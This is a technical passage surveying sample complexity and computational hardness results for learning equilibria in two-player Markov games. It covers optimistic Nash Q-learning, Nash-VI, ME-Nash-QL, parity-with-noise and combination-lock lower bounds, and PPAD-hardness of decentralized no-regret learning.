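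Multiplying this by the scale of the bonus, $\sqrt{H^2S}$, and the number of steps, $H$, gives a total of $\sqrt{H^4S^2AB\,K}$. The average gap over $K$ episodes is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ once $K$ reaches about $H^4S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$, which is Bai and Jin's bound.

### From Nash to coarse correlated equilibrium

VI-ULCB uses data reasonably well but may take far too long to run, because it has to find Nash equilibria of general-sum matrix games. Linear programming solves zero-sum matrix games quickly, but finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game is PPAD-complete, so researchers believe no fast general method exists. Finding the approximate equilibrium that Bai and Jin's proof needs is just as hard. They note that the Lemke–Howson algorithm usually finds a solution efficiently in practice, but it is not guaranteed to.

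Bai and Jin also gave an algorithm, VI-Explore, that avoids the problem. It first explores while ignoring the game's rewards. For each state in turn, the coordinator sets a reward of 1 for reaching that state and 0 for everything else, treats the two players as a single agent with $AB$ actions, and trains that agent to get there. It then solves the estimated game once, using zero-sum matrix games. VI-Explore runs in polynomial time and needs about $H^5S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes when $\varepsilon$ is small, but the coordinator stops learning when exploration ends. Its total duality gap grows like $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ steps, compared with $\sqrt T$ for VI-ULCB.

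Qiaomin Xie and co-authors found a fix in 2020 that keeps exploration and planning together. They replaced the Nash equilibrium with a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). For the two estimates, this is a joint distribution $\pi$ over pairs $(a,b)$ that neither player gains by abandoning for a fixed action:

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\,\overline Q(a,b)\ge\max_{a'}\mathbb E_{\pi}\,\overline Q(a',b),\qquad \mathbb E_{\pi}\,\underline Q(a,b)\le\min_{b'}\mathbb E_{\pi}\,\underline Q(a,b').$$

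These are $A+B$ linear constraints on the $AB$ unknown probabilities, so a linear programme finds a solution in polynomial time. A solution always exists, since every Nash equilibrium is also a CCE.

Two facts make this weaker solution good enough. A player who abandons $\pi$ for a fixed action faces only the opponent's half of it, that is, the opponent's *marginal* policy, so the first inequality can be rewritten as

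$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\,\overline Q(a,b)\ge\max_{a'}\mathbb E_{b\sim\nu}\,\overline Q(a',b),$$

where $\nu$ is the min-player's marginal. The upper estimate therefore still covers a best response to $\nu$, even when the min-player plays $\nu$ on its own. The other fact is that the CCE turns into an equilibrium as the estimates meet. If both matrices equal $Q$, the average payoff under $\pi$ is at least what the max-player can get against $\nu$, which is at least the value of the game. By the same argument for the min-player it is at most the value. Everything in between must be equal, and so the two marginals form a Nash equilibrium of $Q$.

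### Optimistic Nash Q-learning, line by line

Bai and colleagues combined the CCE with Q-learning, in which the coordinator updates its estimates directly and never estimates the transition probabilities. It starts with $\overline Q_h=H$, $\underline Q_h=0$, all visit counts at zero, and a joint policy $\pi_h$ that gives each of the $AB$ pairs the same probability. Then, at each step $h$ of each episode, in the current state $s$:

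1. It draws a pair $(a,b)$ from $\pi_h(\cdot,\cdot\mid s)$, with one draw for both players.
2. It observes the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
3. It adds one to the count for $(s,a,b)$ at step $h$. Call the new count $t$.
4. It moves the upper estimate towards the new sample: $\overline Q_h(s,a,b)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,\overline Q_h(s,a,b)+\alpha_t\big(r+\overline V_{h+1}(s')+\beta_t\big)$.
5. It does the same for the lower estimate, with $\underline V_{h+1}(s')$ and with the bonus subtracted.
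6. It computes a CCE of the two matrices at $s$ and stores it as the new $\pi_h(\cdot,\cdot\mid s)$.
7. It sets $\overline V_h(s)$ and $\underline V_h(s)$ to the averages of $\overline Q_h$ and $\underline Q_h$ under the new $\pi_h$.

The learning rate is $\alpha_t=(H+1)/(H+t)$ and the bonus is $\beta_t=c\sqrt{H^3/t}$. On the first visit $\alpha_1=1$, so the first sample replaces the initial guess. After that, the learning rate is much higher than the $1/t$ of a plain average. With $H=10$, the hundredth visit gets a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.01 in a plain average, and the last ten of the hundred visits get about two-thirds of the total weight.

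This is useful because early samples contain early values of $\overline V_{h+1}$, which are far too high. The exact form of the learning rate also limits how much errors grow. If the estimate at some next state is too high on one visit, that error enters every later estimate that uses the sample, with a smaller weight each time. Under this learning rate, the weights add up to $1+1/H$ over all future visits, so over $H$ steps the error grows by a factor of at most $(1+1/H)^H$, which is less than $e\approx2.72$. With a plain average, the weights $1/t$ have no finite sum, so the same argument gives no useful bound on the error.

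Central control enters this algorithm at two points. The first is the table, because lines 3 to 5 need to know both actions to find the right entry. The second is the draw in line 1. Take a one-step game with two actions each, and suppose the coordinator knows that unmatched pairs pay 0 but knows nothing about the matched ones:

$$\overline Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \underline Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

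One CCE puts probability 1/2 on each matched pair, so a single joint draw from it always gives a pair the players can learn from. If the players drew separately, each would choose either action with probability 1/2, and half the time they would get an unmatched pair and learn nothing. The proof would also fail, because it bounds the uncertainty at a state, here $\overline V-\underline V=1$, by the average uncertainty of the pairs the players visit, which would be only 1/2 under separate draws. Without a coordinator, the players would need shared random numbers to reproduce the joint draw.

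The bonus sum for Nash Q-learning again runs over states and pairs of actions. With a bonus of scale $\sqrt{H^3}$, the total over $H$ steps is $\sqrt{H^5SAB\,K}$, which leads to about $H^5SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. This is a factor of $S$ fewer than for VI-ULCB. The coordinator uses each sample only once, with a value estimate formed before the sample arrived, so the bonus doesn't have to cover every possible value function.

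### Knowing the value without having a safe policy

After that many episodes, the averages of $\overline V_1$ and $\underline V_1$ over the episodes are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, and the value of the game lies between them. The coordinator therefore knows the value to within $\varepsilon$, but it may not have a good policy. In a single-agent problem, knowing the value would nearly amount to having a good policy. In the four-round cycle in matching pennies, however, the average reward equalled the value even though every strategy played was easy to beat.

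Using each sample only once makes this a real problem for Nash Q-learning. Suppose $H=2$, and the coordinator has tried a certain pair at step 1 in episodes 3, 7 and 12, each time landing in state $X$. With $H=2$ the learning rates are $\alpha_1=1$, $\alpha_2=3/4$ and $\alpha_3=3/5$, so the upper estimate for the pair is the reward plus bonuses plus

$$0.1\,\overline V_2^{\,3}(X)+0.3\,\overline V_2^{\,7}(X)+0.6\,\overline V_2^{\,12}(X),$$

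where the superscript gives the episode. Each term limits what a best response could earn in $X$ against the min-player's policy *from that episode*. But other pairs also lead to $X$, and the coordinator may have changed the policy there several times since episode 12. The estimate tells it nothing about the policy it would use now.

Bai and colleagues' solution is to play the mixture that the estimate does describe. After the pair in the example, a player uses its episode 3 policy with probability 0.1, its episode 7 policy with probability 0.3 and its episode 12 policy with probability 0.6. They call the result a *certified policy*. For the max-player, with $\mu_h^k$ its half of the joint policy in episode $k$, it works like this:

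1. Pick an episode $k$ uniformly at random from the $K$ episodes of training.
2. At step $h$, play an action from $\mu_h^k(\cdot\mid s_h)$ and observe the opponent's action.
3. Look up the earlier episodes in which training had visited this state and pair at step $h$, counting only those before episode $k$.
4. Pick one of them at random, with the weights that the learning rate gave them. Call it $k$ from now on, and go on to the next step.

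The min-player does the same with its own policies. Bai and colleagues prove by backward induction that $\overline V_1^k(s_1)$ is an upper bound on what a best response can earn against the min-player's mixture starting from episode $k$, and that $\underline V_1^k(s_1)$ is a lower bound on what the max-player's corresponding mixture earns against a best response. The duality gap of the certified pair is therefore at most the average of $\overline V_1^k-\underline V_1^k$, which is small by the earlier bound on the sum of bonuses, and no further episodes are needed.

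The two players can carry out their certified policies separately, so they need joint draws only during training. But these policies aren't Markov, because the episode a player imitates depends on the history of play. Each player must also observe the opponent's actions and store the policies from all $K$ episodes. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number of stored policies.

### Nash-VI: reusing the data without the extra factor of S

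VI-ULCB reuses all its data at every planning round, so its estimates describe its current policies, but it needs an extra factor of $S$ episodes. Nash Q-learning avoids that factor and ends up with a policy scattered across its own past. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, showed that a coordinator can have both advantages. Their algorithm, Nash-VI, plans as VI-ULCB does, with a CCE in place of the Nash equilibrium and with a second bonus:

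$$\gamma=\frac cH\,\hat P_h\big(\overline V_{h+1}-\underline V_{h+1}\big).$$

VI-ULCB needed a large bonus because the coordinator has to bound the error that $\hat P_h$ introduces when it averages $V_{h+1}^{\dagger,\nu^k}$, a function that depends on the data. That function is the sum of $V_{h+1}^\star$ and a remainder. Since $V_{h+1}^\star$ does not depend on the data, a bonus of order $\sqrt{H^2/t}$ is enough for it. The remainder lies between 0 and $\overline V_{h+1}-\underline V_{h+1}$, so it is small wherever the upper and lower estimates are close, and the coordinator can measure how close they are. The new bonus $\gamma$ covers the error from the remainder, except for a term of order $H^2S/t$, which shrinks quickly.

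One might worry about feeding the uncertainty at one step back into the step before. The factor $1/H$ keeps this under control, since it widens the estimates by a proportion of order $1/H$ at each step and so by no more than a constant over the whole episode. With $\gamma$ the number of episodes falls to about $H^4SAB/\varepsilon^2$. Liu and colleagues then sharpen the ordinary bonus by using the estimated variance of the next state's value instead of its largest possible value, and this saves another factor of $H$. The final bound is

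$$\frac{H^3SAB}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{H^3S^2AB}{\varepsilon}$$

episodes, up to constants and logarithms. Both terms come from sums over states and pairs of actions. The first comes from the $1/\sqrt t$ bonuses, as before, and the second from the leftover.

Nash-VI also has a much simpler output. Because it plans afresh in each episode, $\overline V_1-\underline V_1$ is an upper bound on the duality gap of the policies it is about to play. The coordinator records the episode in which this difference was smallest and outputs the two marginals of that episode's CCE, both of which are ordinary Markov policies. The policies it plays during training improve too. Liu and colleagues bound their total duality gap over $T$ steps by a quantity of order $\sqrt{H^2SAB\,T}$ once $T$ is large, whereas the policies that Nash Q-learning uses to explore may be arbitrarily poor.

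The drawback of Nash-VI is that it solves a linear programme for every state at every step before each episode, and stores transition counts for every possible next state. In a game with 10,000 states, ten actions per player and ten steps, it solves 100,000 linear programmes per episode and stores up to $10^{11}$ counts. Nash Q-learning solves ten linear programmes per episode in the same game.

### ME-Nash-QL: one table and one policy

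*Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) presents ME-Nash-QL, a memory-efficient algorithm designed to combine the light computation of Q-learning with the single Markov policy of Nash-VI. It stores a fixed number of tables of size $SABH$, each with about $10^7$ numbers in the example above, and does not store transition counts or old policies.

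The main device in ME-Nash-QL is a *reference value*. Q-learning gives most of the weight to recent samples, so it makes little use of older data. ME-Nash-QL splits the next state's upper estimate into a reference $\overline V^{\mathrm R}_{h+1}$ and the difference $\overline V_{h+1}-\overline V^{\mathrm R}_{h+1}$. The reference follows the upper estimate until the upper and lower estimates for a state come within 1 of each other, and then the algorithm freezes the reference permanently. Because a frozen reference no longer changes, the coordinator can average it over all its samples with equal weight. The difference still needs recent samples, but it adds less noise because it never exceeds 2, while the estimate itself can be as large as $H$. The lower estimates work the same way.

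Li and colleagues count steps of play where the other papers count episodes. Divided by $H$, their bound is

$$\frac{H^3SAB}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{H^6SAB}{\varepsilon}$$

episodes. The factor $AB$ enters as it did in the other proofs, when they add up the bonuses over all states and pairs. The first term matches Nash-VI's. The second terms determine the *burn-in*, the amount of play before the first term dominates and the headline bound applies. In steps, the burn-in is about $SABH^{10}$ for ME-Nash-QL and $S^3ABH^4$ for Nash-VI, so ME-Nash-QL's is shorter when $S$ is larger than $H^3$.

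The burn-in term can be larger than the leading term. In the same example game, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and constants ignored, the leading term is $10^{11}$ episodes for both algorithms, while the burn-in term is $10^{14}$ for Nash-VI and $10^{13}$ for ME-Nash-QL. Li and colleagues correctly cite Go, with $S=2^{361}$, as a case where $S$ far exceeds $H^3$, but no computer could store even one number per position, so the comparison has no practical meaning for Go.

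The claim that ME-Nash-QL outputs a single policy is more surprising, because its updates, like those of Nash Q-learning, mix estimates from many past episodes. Li and colleagues avoid the nested mixture of policies by never letting the upper estimates rise or the lower estimates fall. An old upper estimate is therefore at least as high as the current one, so if the current one is at least the value of a best response to the current policy, the old one is too.

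That "if" deserves a closer look. The published proof takes $\overline V_h(s)$ to be the average of $\overline Q_h$ under the newest CCE, but the algorithm keeps the previous estimate when that is lower. The two can differ, because a pair of matrices may have several CCEs. Suppose

$$\overline Q=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \underline Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

"Both always play action 2" is a CCE with an average of 1, and "both always play action 1" is a CCE with an average of 2. If the linear programme first returned the action 2 policy and later switched to the action 1 policy, the upper estimate would stay at 1, while a max-player might earn 2 against the new policy. Unless the algorithm's choice among CCEs rules this out, or a further argument covers the case, the guarantee for ME-Nash-QL's policies is less secure than the one for Nash-VI, which never carries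 an estimate over from an earlier plan.

### Can a coordinator avoid the factor AB?

When the players alternate, the one who isn't moving has only a dummy action, so each step has at most $\max(A,B)$ action pairs. Bai and Jin's bound then has $A+B$ in place of $AB$. The matrix game also has only a single row or column, so VI-ULCB runs in polynomial time.

Dropping optimism doesn't remove the factor $AB$. *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (Yueh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses *posterior sampling*. Each player keeps a probability distribution over possible games, draws one game from it before each episode, and plays its half of an equilibrium of that game. This method has no upper and lower tables, so there are no general-sum games to solve. The players draw independently, but both must still see all the actions to update their distributions. The bound on expected regret over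 $K$ episodes is of order $HS\sqrt{ABHK}$. This regret is measured against the value of the game, so the bound doesn't limit the duality gap.

The factor $AB$ is unavoidable for a coordinator that explores without seeing any rewards, as VI-Explore does in its first phase, and computes policies once the rewards arrive. Liu and colleagues prove that any such method needs on the order of $H^2SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case, because a coordinator that doesn't know the rewards can't tell which action pairs will matter and has to learn about all of them. Their own method needs about $H^4SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes when $\varepsilon$ is small, and the same data can be used for many different reward functions. The lower bound doesn't apply to methods that see rewards as they explore, such as V-learning, which avoids the factor.

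## Why is it hard to learn against an opponent who is also learning?

A single reinforcement learner relies on its environment staying the same. If an action led to a good state in 70% of past episodes, the learner estimates a 70% chance of the same result in future, and more episodes improve the estimate. In a Markov game, the other player is part of the environment. If that player is also learning, its strategy changes, so old episodes no longer reflect how it plays.

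### A moving environment

Suppose the min-player uses the policy $\nu^k$ in episode $k$. Yorulmaz and colleagues write out the decision problem that this leaves for the other side. With two players, the max-player faces an MDP with rewards and transitions

$$r_h^k(s,a)=\sum_b \nu_h^k(b\mid s)\,r_h(s,a,b),\qquad P_h^k(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \nu_h^k(b\mid s)\,P_h(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

Both change whenever $\nu^k$ does. Researchers call this *non-stationarity*.

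In the two-step game, matching first actions lead to state $X$, worth 1/2, and different first actions lead to $Y$, worth 1/4. Suppose the min-player takes its first action in 90% of the first 1,000 episodes and in 10% of the next 1,000, while the max-player tries both of its own actions equally often. A max-player who averages over all 2,000 episodes finds that each action led to $X$ half the time, and concludes that both are worth 3/8. But its first action is now worth $0.1\cdot\tfrac12+0.9\cdot\tfrac14=0.275$ and its second is worth 0.475. More data won't correct the mistake if the min-player keeps changing. The values of $X$ and $Y$ also change, because the min-player is adjusting its play there.

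Changing rewards are manageable if the transitions stay fixed. Tian and colleagues cite an algorithm for MDPs in which an adversary picks new rewards for every episode but the transitions do not change. Its regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight is of order $\sqrt{H^3S^2AK}$ over $K$ episodes. With fixed transitions, a learner can use its other episodes to estimate where a different policy would have taken it. It can't do this when the opponent also changes the transitions. A different action at step 1 might have led to a state that the learner did not visit in that episode, so it did not see how the opponent would have played there.

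### Chasing the opponent in circles

Learners can fail even when they know exactly which way to adjust. Let the max-player pick a number $x$ and the min-player a number $y$, with reward $xy$. The equilibrium is $x=y=0$. The reward's slope is $y$ in the max-player's direction and $x$ in the min-player's, so if both take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same moment, the new numbers are

$$x'=x+\eta y,\qquad y'=y-\eta x.$$

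Squaring and adding makes the cross terms cancel:

$$x'^2+y'^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Each round therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. Starting from $(1,0)$ with $\eta=0.1$, the players move to $(1,-0.1)$, then $(0.99,-0.2)$, then $(0.97,-0.299)$. They circle the equilibrium about once every 63 rounds and finish each lap 37% farther out, so after 1,000 rounds they are about 145 times as far away as at the start. A smaller step size slows the spiral but can't turn it inwards, because the factor exceeds 1 for every positive $\eta$.

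Matching pennies has the same structure, except that probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so the players have to cut back any step that goes too far. If they show heads with probabilities $\tfrac12+x$ and $\tfrac12+y$, the expected reward is $\tfrac12+2xy$. The spiral still grows until one player reaches a probability of 0 or 1, and every such point is at least 1/2 away from the equilibrium in the $(x,y)$ plane. After that, a step that isn't cut back never reduces the distance, and a step that is cut back leaves at least one player at 0 or 1, so the players never get closer than 1/2 again.

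In a zero-sum matrix game, the players' average strategies can still converge to an equilibrium even when their current strategies do not. For Markov games, Daskalakis and colleagues address the problem by pairing a fast learner with a slow one.

Players can cycle even in games where, unlike in matching pennies, neither needs to randomise. Anne Condon found this in 1990 for *simple stochastic games*, where only one player chooses in each state and only certain final states give a reward. As Daskalakis and colleagues report, Condon studied *policy iteration*, in which a player computes the value of each of its actions against the opponent's current policy and switches to the best action in every state. If both players do this independently, they can cycle forever, even with exact values. They can also cycle if each switches straight to a best response in every round. But if one player runs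 policy iteration while the other computes a full best response each time, the play converges.

Condon's examples only work in games where play can return to an earlier state. With a fixed horizon and alternating moves, one round of policy iteration solves the last step, because nothing comes after it. The next round solves the step before, and $H$ rounds solve the whole game. This doesn't work when the players move simultaneously, because the last step may itself be matching pennies, where best responses cycle.

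### Why averaging is harder in a Markov game

In a matrix game, the average strategies of two no-regret learners form an approximate equilibrium. The proof requires the reward to be linear in each player's strategy, which is not the case in a Markov game.

Suppose a player earns 1 if it takes its first action at both of two steps, and 0 otherwise. If it takes that action with probability $p_1$ at the first step and $p_2$ at the second, its value is $p_1p_2$. The policies $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both earn 0, but their average, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, earns 1/4. The policies $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ have the same average policy, but they earn 1 and 0, which is 1/2 on average. Averaging two policies can therefore give a result better or worse than the average of their results. This means the value is not convex-concave in the two players' policies, as most convergence proofs for gradient methods in two-player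 games assume it is.

Players can avoid this problem by mixing whole policies. Before each episode, a player picks one of its past episodes at random and plays that episode's policy from start to finish. Against any fixed opponent, its expected return equals the average of the past policies' returns. Bai and colleagues point out that the matrix-game argument then applies again, so if both players had low regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight, their mixtures form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

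Low regret limits what a player with a memory could gain only if the fixed policies in the benchmark include ones that remember the history of play. An opponent who has drawn one of its past policies may reveal which one by its early moves, so the best response to a mixture of Markov policies generally needs a memory.

So this approach needs an algorithm that runs in reasonable time and keeps regret in hindsight low whatever the opponent does. Several such algorithms exist for matrix games, but there is strong evidence that none exists for Markov games.

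### Parity with noise

Bai and colleagues show that such an algorithm would solve *learning parity with noise*, a problem so hard in practice that cryptographers build ciphers on it. Each example in this problem is a random string of $n$ bits with a label. The label is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones at the positions in a secret set $T$ and 0 otherwise, except that with some probability $\alpha<\tfrac12$ the label is wrong. The task is to learn to predict the correct label.

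Without the noise this would be easy, because each example is a linear equation about $T$ and a little more than $n$ of them usually determine $T$. Researchers conjecture that no algorithm solves the noisy problem in time polynomial in $n$.

The matching Markov game has $n+1$ steps, and its state is a single bit that starts at 0. At each of the first $n$ steps, the min-player plays 0 or 1 and the max-player chooses "count" or "skip". The state flips if the min-player plays 1 and the max-player chooses "count". At the last step, the min-player plays one more bit, and the max-player earns 1 if that bit equals the state.

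Suppose the min-player draws a fresh example before each episode, plays its string over the first $n$ steps and plays its label at the end. A max-player who counts at the positions in some set $\hat T$ finishes with the state equal to the parity of the string on $\hat T$. For example, if $n=3$, $T=\{1,3\}$ and the string is 101, a max-player who counts at steps 1 and 3 sees the state flip to 1 and back to 0. The correct label is also 0, so the max-player earns the reward unless the noise has changed the label.

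With $\hat T=T$, the max-player earns $1-\alpha$ on average. With any other set it earns exactly 1/2, because the parities on two different sets agree on exactly half of all strings. A guess that is wrong in one position earns no more than one that is wrong in fifty, so the learner can't improve its guess step by step. The max-player's policy need not correspond to a set, but any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best response predicts the true parity with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon/(1-2\alpha)$. For example, with $\alpha=0.1$, a policy that earns 0.08 less than the best response is wrong about the parity at most 10% of the time. A polynomial-time method for finding best responses would therefore solve parity with noise.

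The opponent in this construction follows one fixed policy and doesn't learn. The policy isn't Markov, because its last move depends on every move it made before. A fixed Markov opponent would leave the max-player with an ordinary MDP, which efficient algorithms can solve. The result holds even if the min-player announces its first $n$ moves at the start of each episode.

The same game rules out efficient no-regret learning. If an algorithm had low regret against this opponent, the policy from a randomly chosen episode would be close to a best response on average, so the algorithm would also solve parity with noise. The opponent can equivalently pick a fixed string of moves before each episode and play it whatever happens, which is a Markov policy chosen independently of the learner's behaviour. So even an opponent that ignores the learner can make low regret computationally intractable,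 provided it changes its policy between episodes. Bai and colleagues credit this regret result to earlier work by Goran Radanovic and co-authors.

These limits apply only to computing time. With $n=100$ and $\alpha=0.1$, a thousand episodes contain enough information to identify $T$, but checking every candidate would mean going through $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) sets.

### The combination lock

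Tian and colleagues prove a limit for unknown games, in which the opponent's actions are hidden. The limit holds even for a learner with unlimited computing power. Their construction is a kind of combination lock, and a slightly simplified version works as follows.

At each of $H$ steps there are two rooms, numbered 0 and 1. The opponent randomly makes one good and the other bad, separately for every step and every episode. The player sees the number of the room it is in, but not whether the room is good. It starts in the good room. In a good room, one of the player's two actions leads to the next good room and the other leads to the next bad room. From a bad room, both actions lead to the next bad room. The player earns 1 with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$ if it finishes in a good room, and with probability $\tfrac12-\delta$ if it finishes in a bad room.

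The right action depends on a fixed, secret combination of bits $x_1,\dots,x_H$. At step $h$, the right action is $x_h$ in room 0 and $1-x_h$ in room 1. So a single Markov policy opens the lock in every episode, and this policy is the benchmark in hindsight.

Suppose $H=3$, the combination is 1, 0, 1, and the good rooms in this episode are 0, 1, 1. The right actions are then 1, 1, 0. If the player wrongly takes action 0 at the second step, it moves to room 0, which is the bad room at the third step. But the player sees only the room number, and room 0 is the good room at that step in half of all episodes. Whatever the player does, it is equally likely to be in room 0 or room 1, so it cannot tell from the room number whether its last action was right.

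Only the final reward is informative, and it depends on the whole combination at once. From the room numbers and its own actions, the player can work out which combination it has just tried. An action taken in room 0 counts as it stands and an action taken in room 1 counts as its opposite, so the actions 1, 1, 0 in rooms 0, 1, 1 amount to trying 1, 0, 1. Each episode therefore tests one of $2^H$ combinations, of which one pays slightly more often than the rest. This is a bandit problem with $2^H$ arms. In the worst case, regret on $N$ arms grows at least like $\sqrt{NK}$ once $K$ is larger than $N$, so here the regret is at least of order

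$$\min\big(\sqrt{2^H K},\;K\big).$$

The proof sets $\delta$ according to the number of episodes, $K$. A larger $\delta$ increases the loss from each failure, but it also makes the right combination easier to recognise once the player tries it. The worst choice for the learner is about $\sqrt{2^H/K}$, capped at 1/4.

The game has only two states per step, two actions for the max-player and four for the opponent. Yet, ignoring constants, the regret per episode takes about $10^8$ episodes to fall to 0.1 when $H=20$, and about $10^{14}$ when $H=40$.

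The lock works only if the max-player cannot see the opponent's actions. In a bad room, the opponent plays one of two actions that keep or switch the room number whatever the max-player does. In a good room, it plays one of its other two actions, which make the next room depend on the max-player's action. A max-player who could see these actions would know as soon as it had entered a bad room, and could then correct the combination one digit at a time, in about $H$ episodes.

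### What if the learner sees more?

Even so, seeing the opponent's actions does not help in general. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) identifies which extra observations do help.

The negative result uses an opponent with a perfect memory. Such an opponent can imitate any *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent sees only clues about the true state. At every second step, the opponent alone decides the next state of the Markov game, and it chooses each state with the probability that the POMDP would give to the corresponding clue. Seeing the opponent's action doesn't help the learner, because the action only reveals the next state, which the learner is about to see anyway. Some POMDPs take exponentially many episodes to learn, so some Markov games against such an opponent do too.

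The learner does better if the opponent reveals its policy after each episode. Because the learner also sees the actions, it can estimate the transition probabilities, and with the revealed policy it can estimate how any policy of its own would have done in that episode. Liu and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight on every policy in the benchmark. After each episode it multiplies each weight by an exponential of that policy's estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty, and it draws its next policy with probability proportional to the weights. The regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. For Markov policies it is at most of order $\sqrt{H^4S^2AB\,K}$.

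| What the learner sees | Benchmark | Opponent | Regret after $K$ episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Best Markov policy | One fixed policy with a memory | At least of order $\min(K,2^H)$ |
| Actions | Best Markov policy | Picks among $H$ Markov policies at random | At least of order $\min(K,2^H)/H$ |
| Actions, and the policy after each episode | Best Markov policy | Any | At most of order $\sqrt K$ |
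| Actions, and the policy after each episode | Best policy of any kind | Picks from a small set of policies | At most of order $\sqrt K$ |
| Actions, and the policy after each episode | Best policy of any kind | Picks among $2^H$ Markov policies | At least of order $\min(K,2^H)$ |

The last row comes from a game with one state and two actions per player, in which only the final step matters and the max-player earns 1 for matching the min-player's move. The min-player picks a random string of moves before each episode, so every algorithm earns 1/2 on average. With $H=41$, a million episodes would almost all start with different sequences of 40 moves. In hindsight, a policy that had memorised which last move followed each sequence would have matched nearly every last move. No learner could have known those moves in advance, and the policy would be useless in the next episode. The bound is correct,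 but here it is due more to an unreasonable benchmark than to a weakness in the learner.

The algorithm in the third row needs few episodes but an impractical amount of computing. With ten states per step, ten steps and two actions, it has to maintain weights for $2^{100}$ deterministic Markov policies. Liu and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve low regret against the best Markov policy, unless randomised algorithms can solve all problems in NP efficiently, which almost no one believes. This holds even if the learner knows the rules of the game, the opponent picks at random from a known list of about $H$ Markov policies, and the opponent reveals its choice after every episode.

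### An adversary and a fellow learner

The opponents in the parity game and the combination lock both play badly. In the parity game, the min-player sees the state before its last move, so it could always choose the other bit and hold the max-player to 0, which makes the value of the game 0. Yet the opponent in the proof lets a max-player who guesses earn 1/2, and one who knows the secret set earn $1-\alpha$. The lock's opponent could likewise keep the player out of the good room at the end of every episode. A learner who earns 1/2 in the parity game is already far above the value of the game, and has high regret only because it could have earned $1-\alpha$ against the same opponent.

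These results show that fully exploiting a flawed opponent is hard. Finding an equilibrium can be much easier, and algorithms run by a coordinator do it in polynomial time. Bai and colleagues call it rather surprising that learning a best response can be harder than learning an equilibrium.

A min-player that was learning to reduce the max-player's reward would have every reason to stop playing actions that increase it. Tian and colleagues state that their lower bound does not apply to self-play. The hardness results rule out designing self-play by running two copies of an efficient algorithm that has low regret against every opponent. They don't rule out one that has low regret only against a copy of itself.

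Low regret when every player uses the same algorithm is enough to find an equilibrium, and the fastest methods for matrix games also rely on every player using them. Foster and colleagues therefore asked whether there is an efficient algorithm for Markov games that gives every player low regret when all of them run it independently.

### When the players' interests are not opposed

For *general-sum* games, in which each player has its own reward, Foster and colleagues proved that the answer is no, even for a single program that is given all the rules of a two-player game and controls both players. The program only has to output a list of pairs of Markov policies, where the two policies in each pair randomise independently and neither player has much regret over the list. If PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, as researchers believe, then no polynomial-time program can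 do this for every game. With three players, and under a slightly stronger assumption, the result extends to policies that depend on the history of play.

The proof builds a Markov game around a general-sum matrix game and turns any such list into an approximate Nash equilibrium of the matrix game. Finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-complete. If the list contains $T$ policy pairs, a player who deviates can watch its opponent's early moves, work out which of the $T$ policies the opponent is using, and respond to that policy for the rest of the episode. Telling the $T$ candidates apart takes only about $\log T$ observations, so this works even for long lists. The players can have low regret against such a deviation only if they are already close to a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game at some point in play.

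In matrix games, by contrast, efficient no-regret algorithms exist for any number of players and any kind of reward. Their low regret leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), which need not be a Nash equilibrium. A matrix game also lasts only one round, so a deviating player has no time to identify the policy it faces.

The result would also not hold if the players shared random numbers, because a program can efficiently compute a CCE of a general-sum Markov game, and players who draw their actions from it jointly have no regret. The problem is hard when every player must randomise separately in every episode. V-learning is efficient and has the players randomise separately while they learn, so it cannot give them all low regret during training in every general-sum game.

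Foster and colleagues prove, without any computational assumptions, that when $m$ players don't know the rules, any algorithm needs a number of episodes exponential in $m$. The bound is weak for games with two or three players, because a program could then estimate all the rules from a reasonable number of episodes.

Yorulmaz and colleagues later extended the analysis to discounted games, which have no fixed end and in which a reward $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as one now. They show that if PPAD-complete problems take close to exponential time, then for every fixed discount factor $\gamma$, no polynomial-time algorithm computes CCEs that consist of a moderate number of independently randomised policies and whose error shrinks polynomially as the game grows.

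They also give an algorithm that comes close to this limit and deals with non-stationarity directly. Each player updates its policy separately in every state and step, using a rule that predicts the next round's values from the last round's. The step sizes are much smaller early in an episode than late. For example, with two steps per episode and $T=10^7$ episodes, the step size is $10^{-4}$ at the first step and $10^{-1}$ at the second, leaving out a common constant. Because all the players change their early moves slowly, the chance of reaching each later state also changes slowly. This gives the players time to adapt their policies at the later steps.

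After $T$ episodes of a game with $H$ steps, the error is of order $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$, even against deviations that can depend on past play. The exponent shrinks as $H$ grows, and with ten steps, cutting the error by a factor of ten takes about $2\times10^{10}$ times as many episodes. After every episode, the players must also see the exact value of each of their own actions in every state. A version that uses only each player's own observed play needs a reachability assumption, and the players must keep their policies fixed for blocks of episodes while they estimate the values.

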